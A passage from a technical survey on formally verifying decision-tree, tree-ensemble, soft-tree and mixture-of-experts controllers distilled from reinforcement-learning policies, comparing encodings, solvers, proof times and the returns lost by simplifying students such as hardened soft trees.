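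The number of paths depends on how the branches are arranged as well as how many there are. A chain of b conditions joined by "else if", the form that DiPRL trains, has only b + 1 paths, because the program stops testing at the first condition that holds. Statements in sequence also have fewer paths if they test the same quantity, because some combinations of results are impossible. For example, an angle cannot be above 5 without being above 0.

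A verifier can also merge the paths after each `if`. After the first `if` above, it would record that the force is between 0 and 2 and continue with one set instead of two. But it would lose the fact that the force is 2 only when the angle is positive, and this looser enclosure may make the proof fail.

Because a loop repeats its branches, one that contains three `if` statements and runs up to ten times has about 1.2 billion paths per control step. The verifier can unroll the loop by copying its body once for each repetition, but only if the number of repetitions has a limit. Otherwise it needs a *loop invariant*, a property that holds before the loop starts and that every repetition preserves. It must also prove that the loop ends, because a controller stuck in a loop never outputs an action.

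Memory enlarges the state that the verifier must track. A yes-or-no flag doubles the number of states, and a counter from 0 to 99 multiplies it by 100. A PID controller that uses the last five pole angles adds four older readings to cart-pole's four variables, so the boxes in the reachable set have eight dimensions instead of four.

Nonlinear arithmetic makes the enclosures looser. Suppose a program computes x(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1. The true result is between 0 and 0.25, but a verifier that encloses the two factors separately multiplies [0, 1] by [0, 1] and gets [0, 1], which is four times too wide. Splitting the range of x in half lowers the upper limit to 0.5 but gives the verifier two cases to check. Solvers can handle products of real variables exactly, but their running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. No algorithm can decide all formulas that also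 contain sines.

### One program, two encodings

How a verifier encodes a program can matter as much as the program's size. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) measured this in *BehaVerify* for *behavior trees*, which are common in robotics and, despite their name, are programs rather than decision trees. Their leaves check conditions or carry out actions, and their inner nodes run their child nodes in order, for example until one succeeds. Engineers usually write behavior trees by hand, but a distilled program with many statements per step poses the same encoding problem.

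BehaVerify translates a behavior tree into a model for nuXmv, a general tool that checks properties over all reachable states. The naive one of its two encodings treats each visit to a node as a separate transition, so it must record which node is active and what every leaf has returned. The other, *fastforwarding*, encodes the combined effect of a whole control step as one transition. Serbinowska and colleagues compared the two on a family of artificial binary trees, with a limit of five minutes per check.

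| Nodes | Fastforwarding | Naive encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s |
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s |
| 519 | 0.24 s | over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | over 5 min |

At 263 nodes, the naive model has about 2²²⁷ conceivable states, of which the program can reach about 74,000. The fastforwarding model has only 1,032 conceivable states, because its size depends on the program's variables and their ranges, not on the number of nodes. These test programs have only a counter and a flag, so a program with many variables could still be hard to verify. Verification produced the same result with both encodings whenever both runs finished.

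Rewriting the program can help too. For a drone controller with more than 30 nodes, nuXmv took 87 seconds to check a height limit. Serbinowska and colleagues moved the controller's memory from special nodes into ordinary shared variables, which cut the time to 0.48 seconds and the reachable states by a factor of about 80. The rewritten controller may behave differently, so the drone must use that version for the check to apply. In the original, a low-battery warning could mask a later critical one, and the drone then failed to land.

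These checks all need variables with finitely many values. Serbinowska and colleagues verified a drone steered by a neural network on a 10 by 10 grid by replacing the network with a table of its outputs for all 10,000 combinations of position and goal. With a table, the size of the network hardly matters, but a 100 by 100 grid would need 100 million rows.

Of two networks trained to replace a route planner, one matched all of its training examples and the other matched 99.95%. Both provably avoided every obstacle, but the second could stop on the way and never reach its goal.

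A neural policy can also be rewritten exactly as a tree. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) does this for common networks, which divide their inputs into regions and compute a linear function in each. The tree uses oblique splits to find the region and always picks the network's action, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network. In tests that tracked reachable sets, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on Mountain Car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole.

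Long horizons remained a problem. When Chang and colleagues instead unrolled all the steps into one formula, verifying a Mountain Car tree with only three leaves took more than 60,000 seconds for horizons beyond 64 steps. On cart-pole, they could not verify any controller beyond ten steps within that time.

### Ensembles and their combinations of leaves

In a tree ensemble, each tree gives every action a score, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. A *random forest* trains its trees separately on random samples of the data, while *gradient boosting* trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If each of B trees has d levels of tests, the ensemble has up to 2^(dB) combinations of leaves. Many of these are impossible because their tests conflict. For example, no input can satisfy x ≤ 0 in one tree and x > 5 in another.

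Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used these contradictions to check single decisions in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*. In one task, forests with 20 levels predicted from six inputs whether two vehicles would collide. Going from 10 to 25 trees raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.5% but lengthened the robustness check from 3 seconds to an hour and a half. In another task, the forests read handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Different trees rarely test the same pixel, so few combinations of paths are contradictory. Listing all the possible combinations for five trees with ten levels had not finished after 72 hours.

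A verifier can avoid the full list by checking only whether the policy ever chooses a target action within a given box of inputs. Veritas, the solver that Devos, Meert and Davis introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), searches the box for the input at which the target's total score exceeds the best rival's by the most. It shrinks the box step by step until the box overlaps only one leaf of each tree. The policy chooses the target action somewhere in the original box if and only if the largest lead is positive.

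### Policy predicate abstraction

Answers about single decisions still have to add up to a proof over many steps. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, developed a method for this, originally for neural policies. It groups states by their answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called *predicates*, and works as follows:

1. Choose some predicates. All states with the same answers form one group.
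2. For each pair of groups and each action, ask a solver whether the first group contains a state in which the policy takes that action and lands in the second group. If so, draw an arrow between the groups.
3. Look for a path of arrows from a starting group to an unsafe group that does not pass through the goal.
4. If there is no such path, the policy is safe. If there is one, check whether an actual episode can follow it.
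5. If an episode can, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, add predicates that break the false path and repeat from step 2.

For example, suppose a robot moves along cells 0 to 999, starts somewhere in the first hundred, and must never enter cell 999. Its policy goes right in cells 0 to 599, stays put in cells 600 to 997, and goes right again in cell 998. The single predicate "the cell is 999" splits the cells into a safe group and an unsafe one, with an arrow from the first to the second because the policy goes right in cell 998. The robot can never reach cell 998 from its starting cells, so the method adds a predicate such as "the cell is at most 600". The robot never leaves the group of cells 0 to 600, so three groups are enough to prove it safe in a corridor of 1,000 cells.

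Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, used Veritas to answer the questions in step 2. Veritas accepts only boxes, but these questions contain equations, such as one that links the next position to the current position and speed, so they turned each equation into extra trees. Wherever the equation fails, the extra trees subtract so much from the target action's score that the action cannot win. The number of extra trees can grow exponentially with the number of variables in an equation, so the method only works if each equation has few variables.

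The ensembles distilled from neural policies had 5 to 30 trees, with depth limits from 4 to 15. The tasks were stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, storing aircraft parts on racks, and steering a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. Each proof was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

The ensembles' fidelity was close to 100% on most tasks with integer variables, and they usually earned about the same reward as their teachers. The exception was the aircraft parts task, where good ensembles were sometimes hard to train. On the integer tasks, every ensemble but one was faster to verify than its teacher, often by orders of magnitude. The one that took longer was a boosted ensemble for the truck task. In several cases the verifier proved the ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, but reached no result for the teacher after 12 hours.

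Much of this speed came from the specialised solver. Replacing Veritas with a general solver, Z3 or Gurobi, made verification take at least ten times as long on everything except the smallest block-stacking problems, where Gurobi was about as fast. On the aircraft task and one version of the truck task, some of nuXmv's standard methods were faster than predicate abstraction when the policy could choose only among the actions possible in each state. But on Turtlebot, which has real-valued variables, every nuXmv method ran out of time or memory.

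The Turtlebot results also show that a proof about the student cannot replace a proof about the teacher. One neural teacher could drive into a wall, but both ensembles copied from it were safe because they turned away at the last step. Jain and colleagues attribute this to chance, since nothing in the training rewarded the difference.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, has since extended the method to systems with random outcomes, where the question is how likely a failure is.

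### Sets of states as decision diagrams

Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, went back to following the reachable set, but stored it in a *binary decision diagram*. This is like a decision tree that tests the binary digits of the state, except that branches can rejoin, so the diagram stores identical parts only once. To check whether 20 digits contain an odd number of ones, a tree needs about a million leaves, while a diagram needs 39 tests in total.

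For each action, the verifier finds the states in the current set where the policy picks that action and applies the action to them. It repeats this until it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states. Computing the policy's choice for every possible state in advance often took far longer than the search, so the best version computes choices only for the states it has just reached. For an ensemble of 20 trees that stacks six blocks, this version finished in 138 seconds, while every version that computed all the choices in advance ran out of time or memory.

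Schubert and Höller ran this version and predicate abstraction on the same 30 ensembles, with the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. All the ensembles were for tasks with integer variables. Grouping their results by number of trees shows how unpredictable large ensembles are.

| Trees | Ensembles | Solved by predicate abstraction | Solved by incremental diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 11, in 2 to 19 s | 12, in 10 s or less |
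| 10 | 8 | 8, in 2 to 2,118 s | 8, in 12 s or less |
| 20 or 30 | 10 | 7, in 4 to 12,140 s | 7, in up to 1,459 s |

The table probably exaggerates the effect of the number of trees. Jain and colleagues picked each ensemble by its reward and preferred smaller ones only in a tie, so the large ensembles tend to belong to the harder tasks. The inputs also affect verification time. Two of the six-block ensembles have 20 trees and a depth limit of 8, but one also has input variables that describe the cost of actions. Verifying that one took 138 seconds instead of 8 with diagrams, and 3,153 instead of 58 with predicate abstraction.

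The incremental version failed to verify three ensembles. Two were forests with a depth limit of 15, and the slower approach of preparing all the choices in advance verified both in one to two and a half hours. The third stacks eight blocks, and no method settled whether its policy is safe. The incremental version could only rule out failures within the first 28 steps.

### Teams of drones

If one drone can be in S states, a team of N drones can be in S^N. Farooq and Iqbal dealt with this growth by checking the drones in pairs. In their study, three to seven drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. Each drone sees only its immediate surroundings and can send one of 128 messages to drones within eight cells.

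The trees needed better inputs before any verification, so Farooq and Iqbal added groups of features one at a time and fitted trees with a depth limit of 15 after each addition.

| Inputs for a team of five | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 14 raw observations | 78.2% |
| With positions and distances | 89.4% |
| With messages and the number of neighbours | 94.7% |
| With the progress of the task | 97.9% |

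The features added 19.7 points, while raising the depth limit from 10 to 15 with all features in place added 6.7. Every feature must also be included in the verifier's model, where features that depend on the past, such as recent rewards, need extra memory variables. In this study, those variables enlarged each drone's state space by less than 12%.

The verification used PRISM, a tool that computes probabilities in systems with random transitions:

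1. Translate each drone's tree into a PRISM model.
2. For each pair of drones, compute the probability that they collide within 200 steps. A statistical model stands in for the rest of the team.
3. Add up the results for all pairs. The sum is at least as large as the probability of any collision in the team.

| Drones | Pairs | Fidelity | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.2% | 18 min | 0.8 GB |
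| 5 | 10 | 97.9% | 52 min | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 21 | 96.8% | 3 h 46 min | 12.4 GB |

Memory use roughly quadruples with every two drones added, so nine drones would need about 50 GB if this trend continued. Farooq and Iqbal expect teams of more than seven or eight drones to need a further division into groups. Their formula for the time, 3.8 × N^2.9 minutes, is too inaccurate for planning, because it gives almost seven hours for the five-drone team that took 52 minutes.

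The team of five drones satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The collision probability was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The team failed two performance properties: it captured all three targets with a probability of 43.8% instead of the required 50%, and the drones did not divide up their roles often enough.

The type of message made a large difference. Trees copied from two kinds of policy with continuous messages reached only 86.3% and 84.7% fidelity, and verification took about three hours. PRISM needs a finite number of messages, so Farooq and Iqbal first sorted the continuous ones into 128 groups. This grouping does not explain the lower fidelity, because trees that read the raw continuous messages did no better, at about 85%.

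### Which of the drone results are estimates

Farooq and Iqbal state that they verified a probabilistic approximation and do not claim provably conservative bounds. Step 3 is sound, but only if the probabilities for the pairs are correct, and these are based on estimates.

In each leaf, the PRISM model takes the tree's action with a probability that averages 0.94 and depends on how well that leaf predicted the network's actions on separate test data. Otherwise, it takes a random action. A real network's deviations from the tree may not be random, and they could cluster in dangerous situations. Removing the randomness from the model changed the collision probability only from 0.3% to 0.25%.

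The model of the other drones is weaker evidence. Farooq and Iqbal estimated it from 1,000 recorded episodes, sorted into 48 kinds of situation with a median of 87 samples each. At 95% confidence, a move that never occurs in 87 independent samples could still have a probability as high as 3.4%, so the model is a poor basis for ruling out rare collisions.

They also estimate that each pair's probability could be wrong by up to 0.08 percentage points, which adds up to 1.68 points over the 21 pairs of a seven-drone team. Added to the computed 0.41%, this error would bring the total to about 2.1%, which is above the 1% limit, though they mistakenly write that the total would still be well below it. To account for the error, they propose replacing the estimated probabilities with confidence intervals. They expect this to raise the five-drone result to about 0.8% and to take two to three times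 as long, but they have not yet done it.

Applying the trees' results to the neural networks also relies on statistical evidence, because the horizon-times-error bound is useless at this fidelity. The networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes, close to the 0.3% computed for the trees. They captured all targets in 48.2% of episodes, compared with 43.8% for the trees. The simulation used the same random starting positions as the proof, so neither covers drones that start in a tight cluster.

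### Choosing a size before verification

In the drone study, raising the depth limit from 15 to 20 increased each tree from about 1,800 tests to 4,200. Fidelity rose by 0.4 points and verification took 71% longer, but the same number of properties passed. Farooq and Iqbal reasonably kept the smaller trees. An even smaller tree might have been enough, since fidelity was 95.4% at a limit of 12, but they give no verification results for that limit.

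A good rule of thumb is to verify the smallest student that earns the required return, and to estimate the cost from short proofs before attempting the full one:

1. Train students whose sizes roughly double, such as trees with 15, 31 and 63 tests or ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 trees.
2. Pick the smallest one with a sufficient return, whatever its fidelity.
3. Verify this student for 5, 10 and 15 steps and record the times. If they are 2, 20 and 200 seconds, every five steps multiply the time by ten, and a 30-step proof would take more than two days.
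4. If the full proof would take too long, try a better encoding, fewer inputs or a shorter horizon before accepting a lower return.

The short proofs are worth running because the size of a tree or ensemble alone is a poor predictor of how hard verification will be. Their estimate can still be too high or too low if the sets behave differently at later steps.

Ten trees is a sensible initial upper limit for ensembles with integer variables, because the incremental method verified all 20 ensembles of that size or smaller within 12 seconds. In a program, replacing independent `if` statements with an "else if" chain helps wherever the task allows it. For a team, the engineer should divide the permitted risk among the pairs before training. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so a team limit of 1% leaves less than 0.05% for each pair. Ten drones form 45 pairs, which leaves about 0.02% each.

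## Soft trees and mixtures of experts as richer targets

If every tree small enough to verify performs too poorly, an engineer can change the kind of student instead of its size. A *soft tree* follows all its branches and averages the results. A *mixture of experts* has several small controllers and a formula, the *gate*, that chooses among or blends them. Both can match a teacher more closely than an ordinary yes-or-no tree (a *hard tree*) with the same number of parts. However, they can be much harder to verify, and simplifying them to make verification easier may remove that advantage.

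### How a soft tree works

Each test in a soft tree computes a weighted sum of the state variables and turns it into a probability. A state x goes left with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b))),

and right with probability 1 − p(x). Here w is the list of weights, b is the threshold, and α sets how steeply the probability rises around the threshold. This S-shaped function is called a sigmoid. The probability P_k(x) of reaching leaf k is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted average

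π(x) = Σ P_k(x) a_k,

where a_k is the output of leaf k. For a continuous action a_k is a number, and for a choice among fixed actions it is a list of probabilities.

A soft tree with one test and two leaves, −1 and +1, can output any force between them, while a hard tree of the same size can output only those two values. *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (2023) notes that a shallow soft tree can match a deep hard one in practice, although the soft tree has to evaluate every leaf for each prediction.

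Soft trees also suit gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Suppose a tree has one test, with outputs a_L on the left and a_R on the right. The effect of moving the threshold is

∂π/∂b = −α (a_L − a_R) p(1 − p).

The corresponding derivative is zero for almost every state in a hard tree. Because states near the threshold contribute to the gradient in a soft tree, training can adjust all the tests together, whereas CART chooses them one at a time. This advantage shrinks as the tests become steeper, because a larger α leaves fewer states close enough to the threshold to contribute much. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the threshold but only about 0.00005 where α(w·x − b) is 10.

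The training method matters too. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) analysed a chain of four states in which the best threshold is 2.5. With Q-learning, which learns action values, the update vanished at five thresholds, only one of which was the best. With policy gradient, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, it vanished only at about 2.465. They therefore trained their soft trees by policy gradient, without a neural teacher.

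### What hardening removes

A person cannot follow a single path through a soft tree, so researchers often convert it into a hard one after training. This is called *hardening*. Silva and colleagues did it as follows:

1. In each test, keep only the variable with the largest weight.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight, so that the test compares one variable with a constant.
3. Replace the probability with a yes-or-no decision.
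4. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

The first step can drop a variable the controller needs. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) quote a simple cart-pole rule that pushes right if 3θ + ω > 0, where θ is the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity. Hardening reduces this to θ > 0. Suppose the pole leans right by 0.05 but is swinging left at 0.5. The original sum is −0.35, so the rule pushes left to slow the swing. The hardened rule keeps pushing right until the pole has passed upright, so the pole overshoots.

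The third step can change the action even if every test keeps all its weights. Suppose the top test sends a state down the left branch with probability 0.6, the next test sends it to a "push right" leaf with probability 0.6, and every other leaf is "push left". The soft tree gives "push right" a probability of 0.36, so it chooses "push left". The hard tree takes the more probable branch at both tests and chooses "push right".

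The table shows average returns before and after hardening. Silva and colleagues trained their trees by reinforcement learning, while Ding and colleagues trained theirs to imitate hand-written controllers.

| Student | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, Silva and colleagues | Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 |
| | Lunar Lander | 98 | −88 |
| | Wildfire tracking with two drones | −32.0 | −36.4 |
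| | StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Soft tree, Ding and colleagues | Cart-pole (3 levels) | 500 | 42.5 |
| | Lunar Lander (5 levels) | 191 | −94 |
| Cascading tree, Ding and colleagues | Cart-pole (2 + 2 levels) | 500 | 489 |
| | Lunar Lander (3 + 2 levels) | 200 | 7 |

Two cart-pole results show that the performance lost by hardening a soft tree is hard to predict. Silva and colleagues hardened their best-performing trees and lost almost nothing. Ding and colleagues averaged five training runs, and the average fell from 500 steps to about 40 after hardening at every tree depth they tried. An engineer therefore can't rely on a hardened tree without measuring its return again.

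Even so, on all four tasks the hardened trees from Silva and colleagues beat CART trees fitted to the best model's recorded actions. On cart-pole, the CART tree averaged only 66 steps.

### Why cascading trees lose less

A *cascading decision tree* consists of two soft trees in sequence. Each leaf of the first tree computes a few features, each a weighted sum of the state variables. The second tree tests only these features and selects the action. Sharing the features saves parameters. For example, fifteen tests on eight variables need 120 weights, while fifteen tests on two shared features need 30, plus 16 to compute the features. The saving shrinks if the first tree has many leaves, since each leaf has its own features.

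On cart-pole, the three cascading trees that Ding and colleagues tested still lasted between 489 and 500 steps after hardening. The smallest has 38 parameters, and hardening removes only six, none of them among the 16 weights that compute the features, so the hardened tree still compares weighted sums with constants. This suggests that cascading trees keep their performance largely because hardening turns them into oblique trees rather than axis-aligned ones. A verifier then has to handle splits on weighted sums of variables.

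Lunar Lander shows that this is not always enough. Hardening only the second part of the 3 + 2 tree left a return of 151, while hardening only the first part reduced it to −14. Most of the loss therefore came from the tests that decide which features to use. The exact figures are uncertain because returns varied by more than 100 points, but the drop is still large.

Ding and colleagues also found that trees trained in the same way could differ greatly. Two soft trees for Lunar Lander were 0.50 apart on average on a measure of distance between their weights, compared with 0.92 between a trained tree and a random one. They conclude that such copies are unreliable as explanations of the teacher. This unreliability matters less to an engineer who intends to run the tree instead of the teacher.

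### Training a hard tree with soft gradients

Hardening loss arises because training improves the soft tree, but the engineer then uses the hard one. The *straight-through* method avoids this by choosing every action during training with the hard tree, but computing the gradient as if its tests were soft. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* gives an example with weights (2, 1), a threshold of 1 and a state of (2, 3). The method keeps only the larger weight, so the test value is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the state goes left. For the gradient, it uses the slope of the sigmoid at 3, where the probability of going left is 0.95. Training can use this slope to adjust the threshold, even though the decision was all or nothing.

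*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with hardening. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | Tree trained as a hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
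| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −191 |
| Lunar Lander | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |

On the first three tasks, the directly trained hard tree was almost as good as the soft one, so the conversion caused the large drops, not a limit on what hard trees can represent. The directly trained trees are small, averaging about 50 nodes after pruning. König and colleagues started from trees of this kind for their 200-step proofs on Mountain Car.

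On Lunar Lander, by contrast, the hard tree earned 298 points less than the network even though there was no hardening loss. The axis-aligned tests are a likely cause, since Engelhardt and colleagues solved this task with two-level oblique trees, but the training may also have failed to find a better tree.

### One gate in place of a staircase

A mixture of experts separates the choice of region from the choice of action. With E experts, the usual gate gives expert i the weight

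g_i(x) = e^(θ_i·x) / (e^(θ_1·x) + … + e^(θ_E·x)),

where θ_i·x is a weighted sum of the state variables, including a constant term. This formula is called softmax. With a *soft gate*, the output is the weighted average Σ g_i(x) π_i(x), where π_i is the policy of expert i. With a *hard gate*, the expert with the largest weight acts alone. For two experts, the softmax formula reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so a soft tree with one test is the same thing as a soft mixture of two fixed outputs.

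For example, take a grid of 5 by 5 squares with coordinates from 0 to 4. The teacher goes left if x + y is at most 3 and right otherwise. A hard axis-aligned tree needs at least nine leaves:

1. The five squares with x + y = 4 need separate "right" leaves. A box that contains two of them also contains a square below the diagonal, where the teacher goes left.
2. The four squares with x + y = 3 need separate "left" leaves, because a box that contains two of them also contains a square where the teacher goes right.

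On an N by N grid, the same argument gives at least 2N − 1 leaves, or 19 when N is 10. A mixture needs only two experts at any size. One always goes left, the other always goes right, and the gate prefers the second when

1.06x + 1.11y − 4 > 0.

At (1, 2) the left side is −0.72, so the "right" expert has a weight of 0.33 and the controller goes left. At (2, 2) the left side is 0.34, so the weight is 0.58 and the controller goes right.

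This gate comes from Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), who introduced *MoËT*. In their version of the grid, walls block some squares, so the hard trees are smaller. VIPER needed 9 nodes on the 5 by 5 grid and 21 on the 10 by 10 grid, while the mixture was the same size on both.

A single oblique split would work just as well here. A mixture is more useful when each expert is a tree or a linear formula, because one oblique boundary can then separate two regions that need quite different rules.

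### MoËT compared with VIPER

MoËT uses hard decision trees as experts and a linear softmax gate. It replaces the tree-fitting step in VIPER's loop with the following procedure:

1. Start with a random gate.
2. For each recorded state, work out how responsible each expert is for it. An expert's share is large if the gate favors it there and it predicts the teacher's action well.
3. Fit each expert with CART, counting each state in proportion to that expert's share.
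4. Adjust the gate by gradient descent so that it sends states to the experts responsible for them.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Only the gate needs a gradient, so the experts can remain ordinary trees.

Vasic and colleagues increased VIPER's depth limit until performance stopped improving, which took 8 levels on cart-pole, 20 on Lunar Lander and 30 on Atari Pong. They then compared the best VIPER trees with the best mixtures of experts. On cart-pole, both methods reached the full return of 200, but the mixture's fidelity was over 99%, compared with 97% for VIPER. The best VIPER tree had six levels of tests, while the best mixture had two experts, each with a fixed action. On Pong, both scored a perfect 21, and the mixture again had higher fidelity. On Lunar Lander, the best hard-gate mixture scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215, although their teacher averaged only 191.

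The cart-pole result is really evidence for oblique splits, since a mixture of two fixed actions is a single oblique split. The Lunar Lander comparison probably favors the mixtures somewhat, because Vasic and colleagues chose the best of many models and MoËT had more settings to vary. But when they reran the selected models, the mixtures still beat VIPER in most cases.

They verified the hard-gate mixtures on cart-pole with Z3, using the same ten-step property and linear physics as Bastani and colleagues, and every mixture passed. Verification took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts affected the time more than their depth did. This is consistent with the number of possible expert sequences over ten steps, which is 1,024 for two experts and about a billion for eight.

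### Linear experts for walking robots

For continuous actions, each expert can be a linear formula. Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024) used eight such experts and a hard linear gate in *SMoSE*. They trained the gate and the experts together by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and added a penalty to stop the gate from relying on only a few experts. The table compares the mixture's average returns with those of two neural networks trained by the same algorithm, the smaller of which has about as many parameters as the whole mixture.

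| Task | SMoSE | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 72 | 69 |

On Walker2d, a controller made of eight formulas and a gate came within 4% of the reward earned by a network with 73,484 parameters. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it earned only about 62% as much as the network. Every controller in the table scored poorly on Swimmer, but a small hard tree copied from a better teacher had scored 355 on that task, so the training algorithm is probably the problem.

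More experts helped on some tasks. On HalfCheetah, the return rose from 6,350 with three experts to 7,310 with eight and 7,925 with sixteen, but going to thirty-two added only 45 points. Adding still more experts will probably not close the gap to the large network.

Even linear formulas can be hard to interpret. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm must touch a target, and one expert mostly pushes the arm away from it. Vincze and colleagues suggest that this builds momentum for the other experts to use. To make the gate easier to read, they also fitted a small CART tree for each expert to predict when that expert is active. These trees only approximate the gate, so a proof about them would not cover the controller.

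Hard gates also bring back one of the problems with smooth control. Neighbouring experts usually give different torques at the border between their regions, so the output jumps when the robot crosses it. A soft gate removes the jump by blending the experts.

Recent work has moved in both directions. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) copies a neural policy into linear experts and assigns each state to the expert with the nearest centre. It tests the method on a simple navigation task and continuous Mountain Car. *SAC-MoE* (2025) blends several experts to control systems whose physics switches between modes. *Generalist AI Control* (2026) uses a soft gate to blend experts that are three-layer neural networks, so the mixture is at least as hard to verify as one of those networks.

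### Which solver can check each target

A hard gate is convenient for a verifier because the exponentials disappear. All the weights share the same denominator, and a larger score always gives a larger exponential, so expert i has the largest weight exactly when

θ_i·x ≥ θ_j·x for every other expert j.

With eight experts, this is seven linear inequalities. The nearest-centre rule is also linear, because comparing the distances to two centres cancels the squared terms. If the physics is linear too, the whole unrolled problem stays in linear arithmetic. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which checks models of earthquake damage, notes that solvers for such formulas always terminate. They may still take a very long time.

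A soft gate usually keeps the exponentials, but there is a useful exception. Suppose two experts choose between pushing left and right, and let d_i be the probability of "left" minus the probability of "right" in the active leaf of expert i. With scores s₁ and s₂, the mixture pushes left when

e^(s₁) d₁ + e^(s₂) d₂ > 0.

If d₁ is positive and d₂ is negative, this condition is equivalent to s₁ − s₂ > ln(−d₂/d₁). The right side is a constant, so the condition is linear in the state. An engineer can therefore keep the soft gate in a mixture of two trees with fixed actions and still use a solver such as Z3, as long as they round the constant safely. With three or more experts, the exponentials generally remain.

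For those cases and for soft trees, an engineer can use dReal, a solver that accepts sigmoids and softmax. *Generate and Verify* (2020) explains that dReal divides the space of possible values into smaller and smaller boxes until it reaches a set precision. It may return "unknown", and a finer precision may not settle the question.

A verifier can also track the reachable set. A soft tree with continuous actions has no sudden jumps, so the verifier does not have to split the set at every threshold. It must instead bound the sigmoids, which is much the same problem as verifying a neural network.

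| Target | What it can represent | Suitable solver | Largest closed-loop proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tree | Boxes, with one fixed action in each | Z3, or reachable sets of boxes or zonotopes | 177 nodes for 30 steps (quadrotor); 200 steps from every standard start (continuous Mountain Car) |
| Soft tree | Smooth actions and curved boundaries | dReal, or reachability tools for neural networks | None in the studies by Silva, Ding or Marton and colleagues |
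| Hardened soft tree | The same as a hard tree, with slanted boundaries if it keeps its weighted sums | The same as for a hard tree, with looser enclosures for slanted cuts | None in the studies by Silva, Ding or Marton and colleagues |
| Mixture with a soft gate | Smooth blends of several controllers | dReal; Z3 for two trees with fixed actions | None; Vasic and colleagues left it to future work |
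| Mixture with a hard gate | Slanted regions, each with its own tree or linear formula | Z3 | 10 steps of cart-pole with up to 8 experts |

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* argues that a verifier can check its linear-leaf trees in time proportional to their size, but this applies only to checking single decisions.

### Is a rich target as hard to verify as the network?

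A student rich enough to match the network may be just as hard to verify. This is largely true of soft trees, since a soft tree is a neural network with a particular layout. Vasic and colleagues argue that restricted gates are different because a hard linear gate leads to formulas that ordinary solvers can handle, while encoding a network directly requires nonlinear arithmetic.

Their reply is too simple for many modern networks. A network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or a linear function of their input, also leads to linear constraints. The difficulty is the number of cases. The small HalfCheetah network in the SMoSE comparison has 1,842 parameters, which corresponds to two hidden layers of 30 units. Each unit can be on or off, so there are up to 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, although most probably never occur. The mixture has a similar number of parameters but only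 eight cases. This is an advantage, but its return is 19% lower than the small network's.

The advantage shrinks as the engineer adds experts to match the network. Eight experts allow about 10⁹ sequences of experts over ten steps, while 32 allow about 10¹⁵. The advantage also disappears if the teacher is small. Vasic and colleagues' cart-pole teacher had a single layer of eight neurons. If these are ReLU units, they divide the four-dimensional state space into at most 163 linear regions, so checking the teacher directly might not take much longer than checking a mixture of eight trees. Vasic and colleagues give no verification time for the teacher, and Vincze and colleagues report no proofs.

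An engineer can settle this for a particular task by running the same short proof on the mixture and on the smallest network that achieves the same return. A sensible first attempt is a hard gate with two experts, adding a third only if two don't achieve the return needed. The controller must also use the hard gate when it runs, because a proof for the hard version does not cover a controller that blends its experts.

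## Was there a better tree? Separating poor search from a student that is too small

Before replacing a weak tree with a larger or richer student, an engineer should check whether a better tree of the same size exists. Finding one proves that the original search fell short. Failing to find one after repeated training runs is only weak evidence that none exists, because training may keep missing it. To show that the tree is too small, the engineer needs an upper bound on the reward that any tree of that size can achieve.

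### How copying a good teacher wastes a small tree

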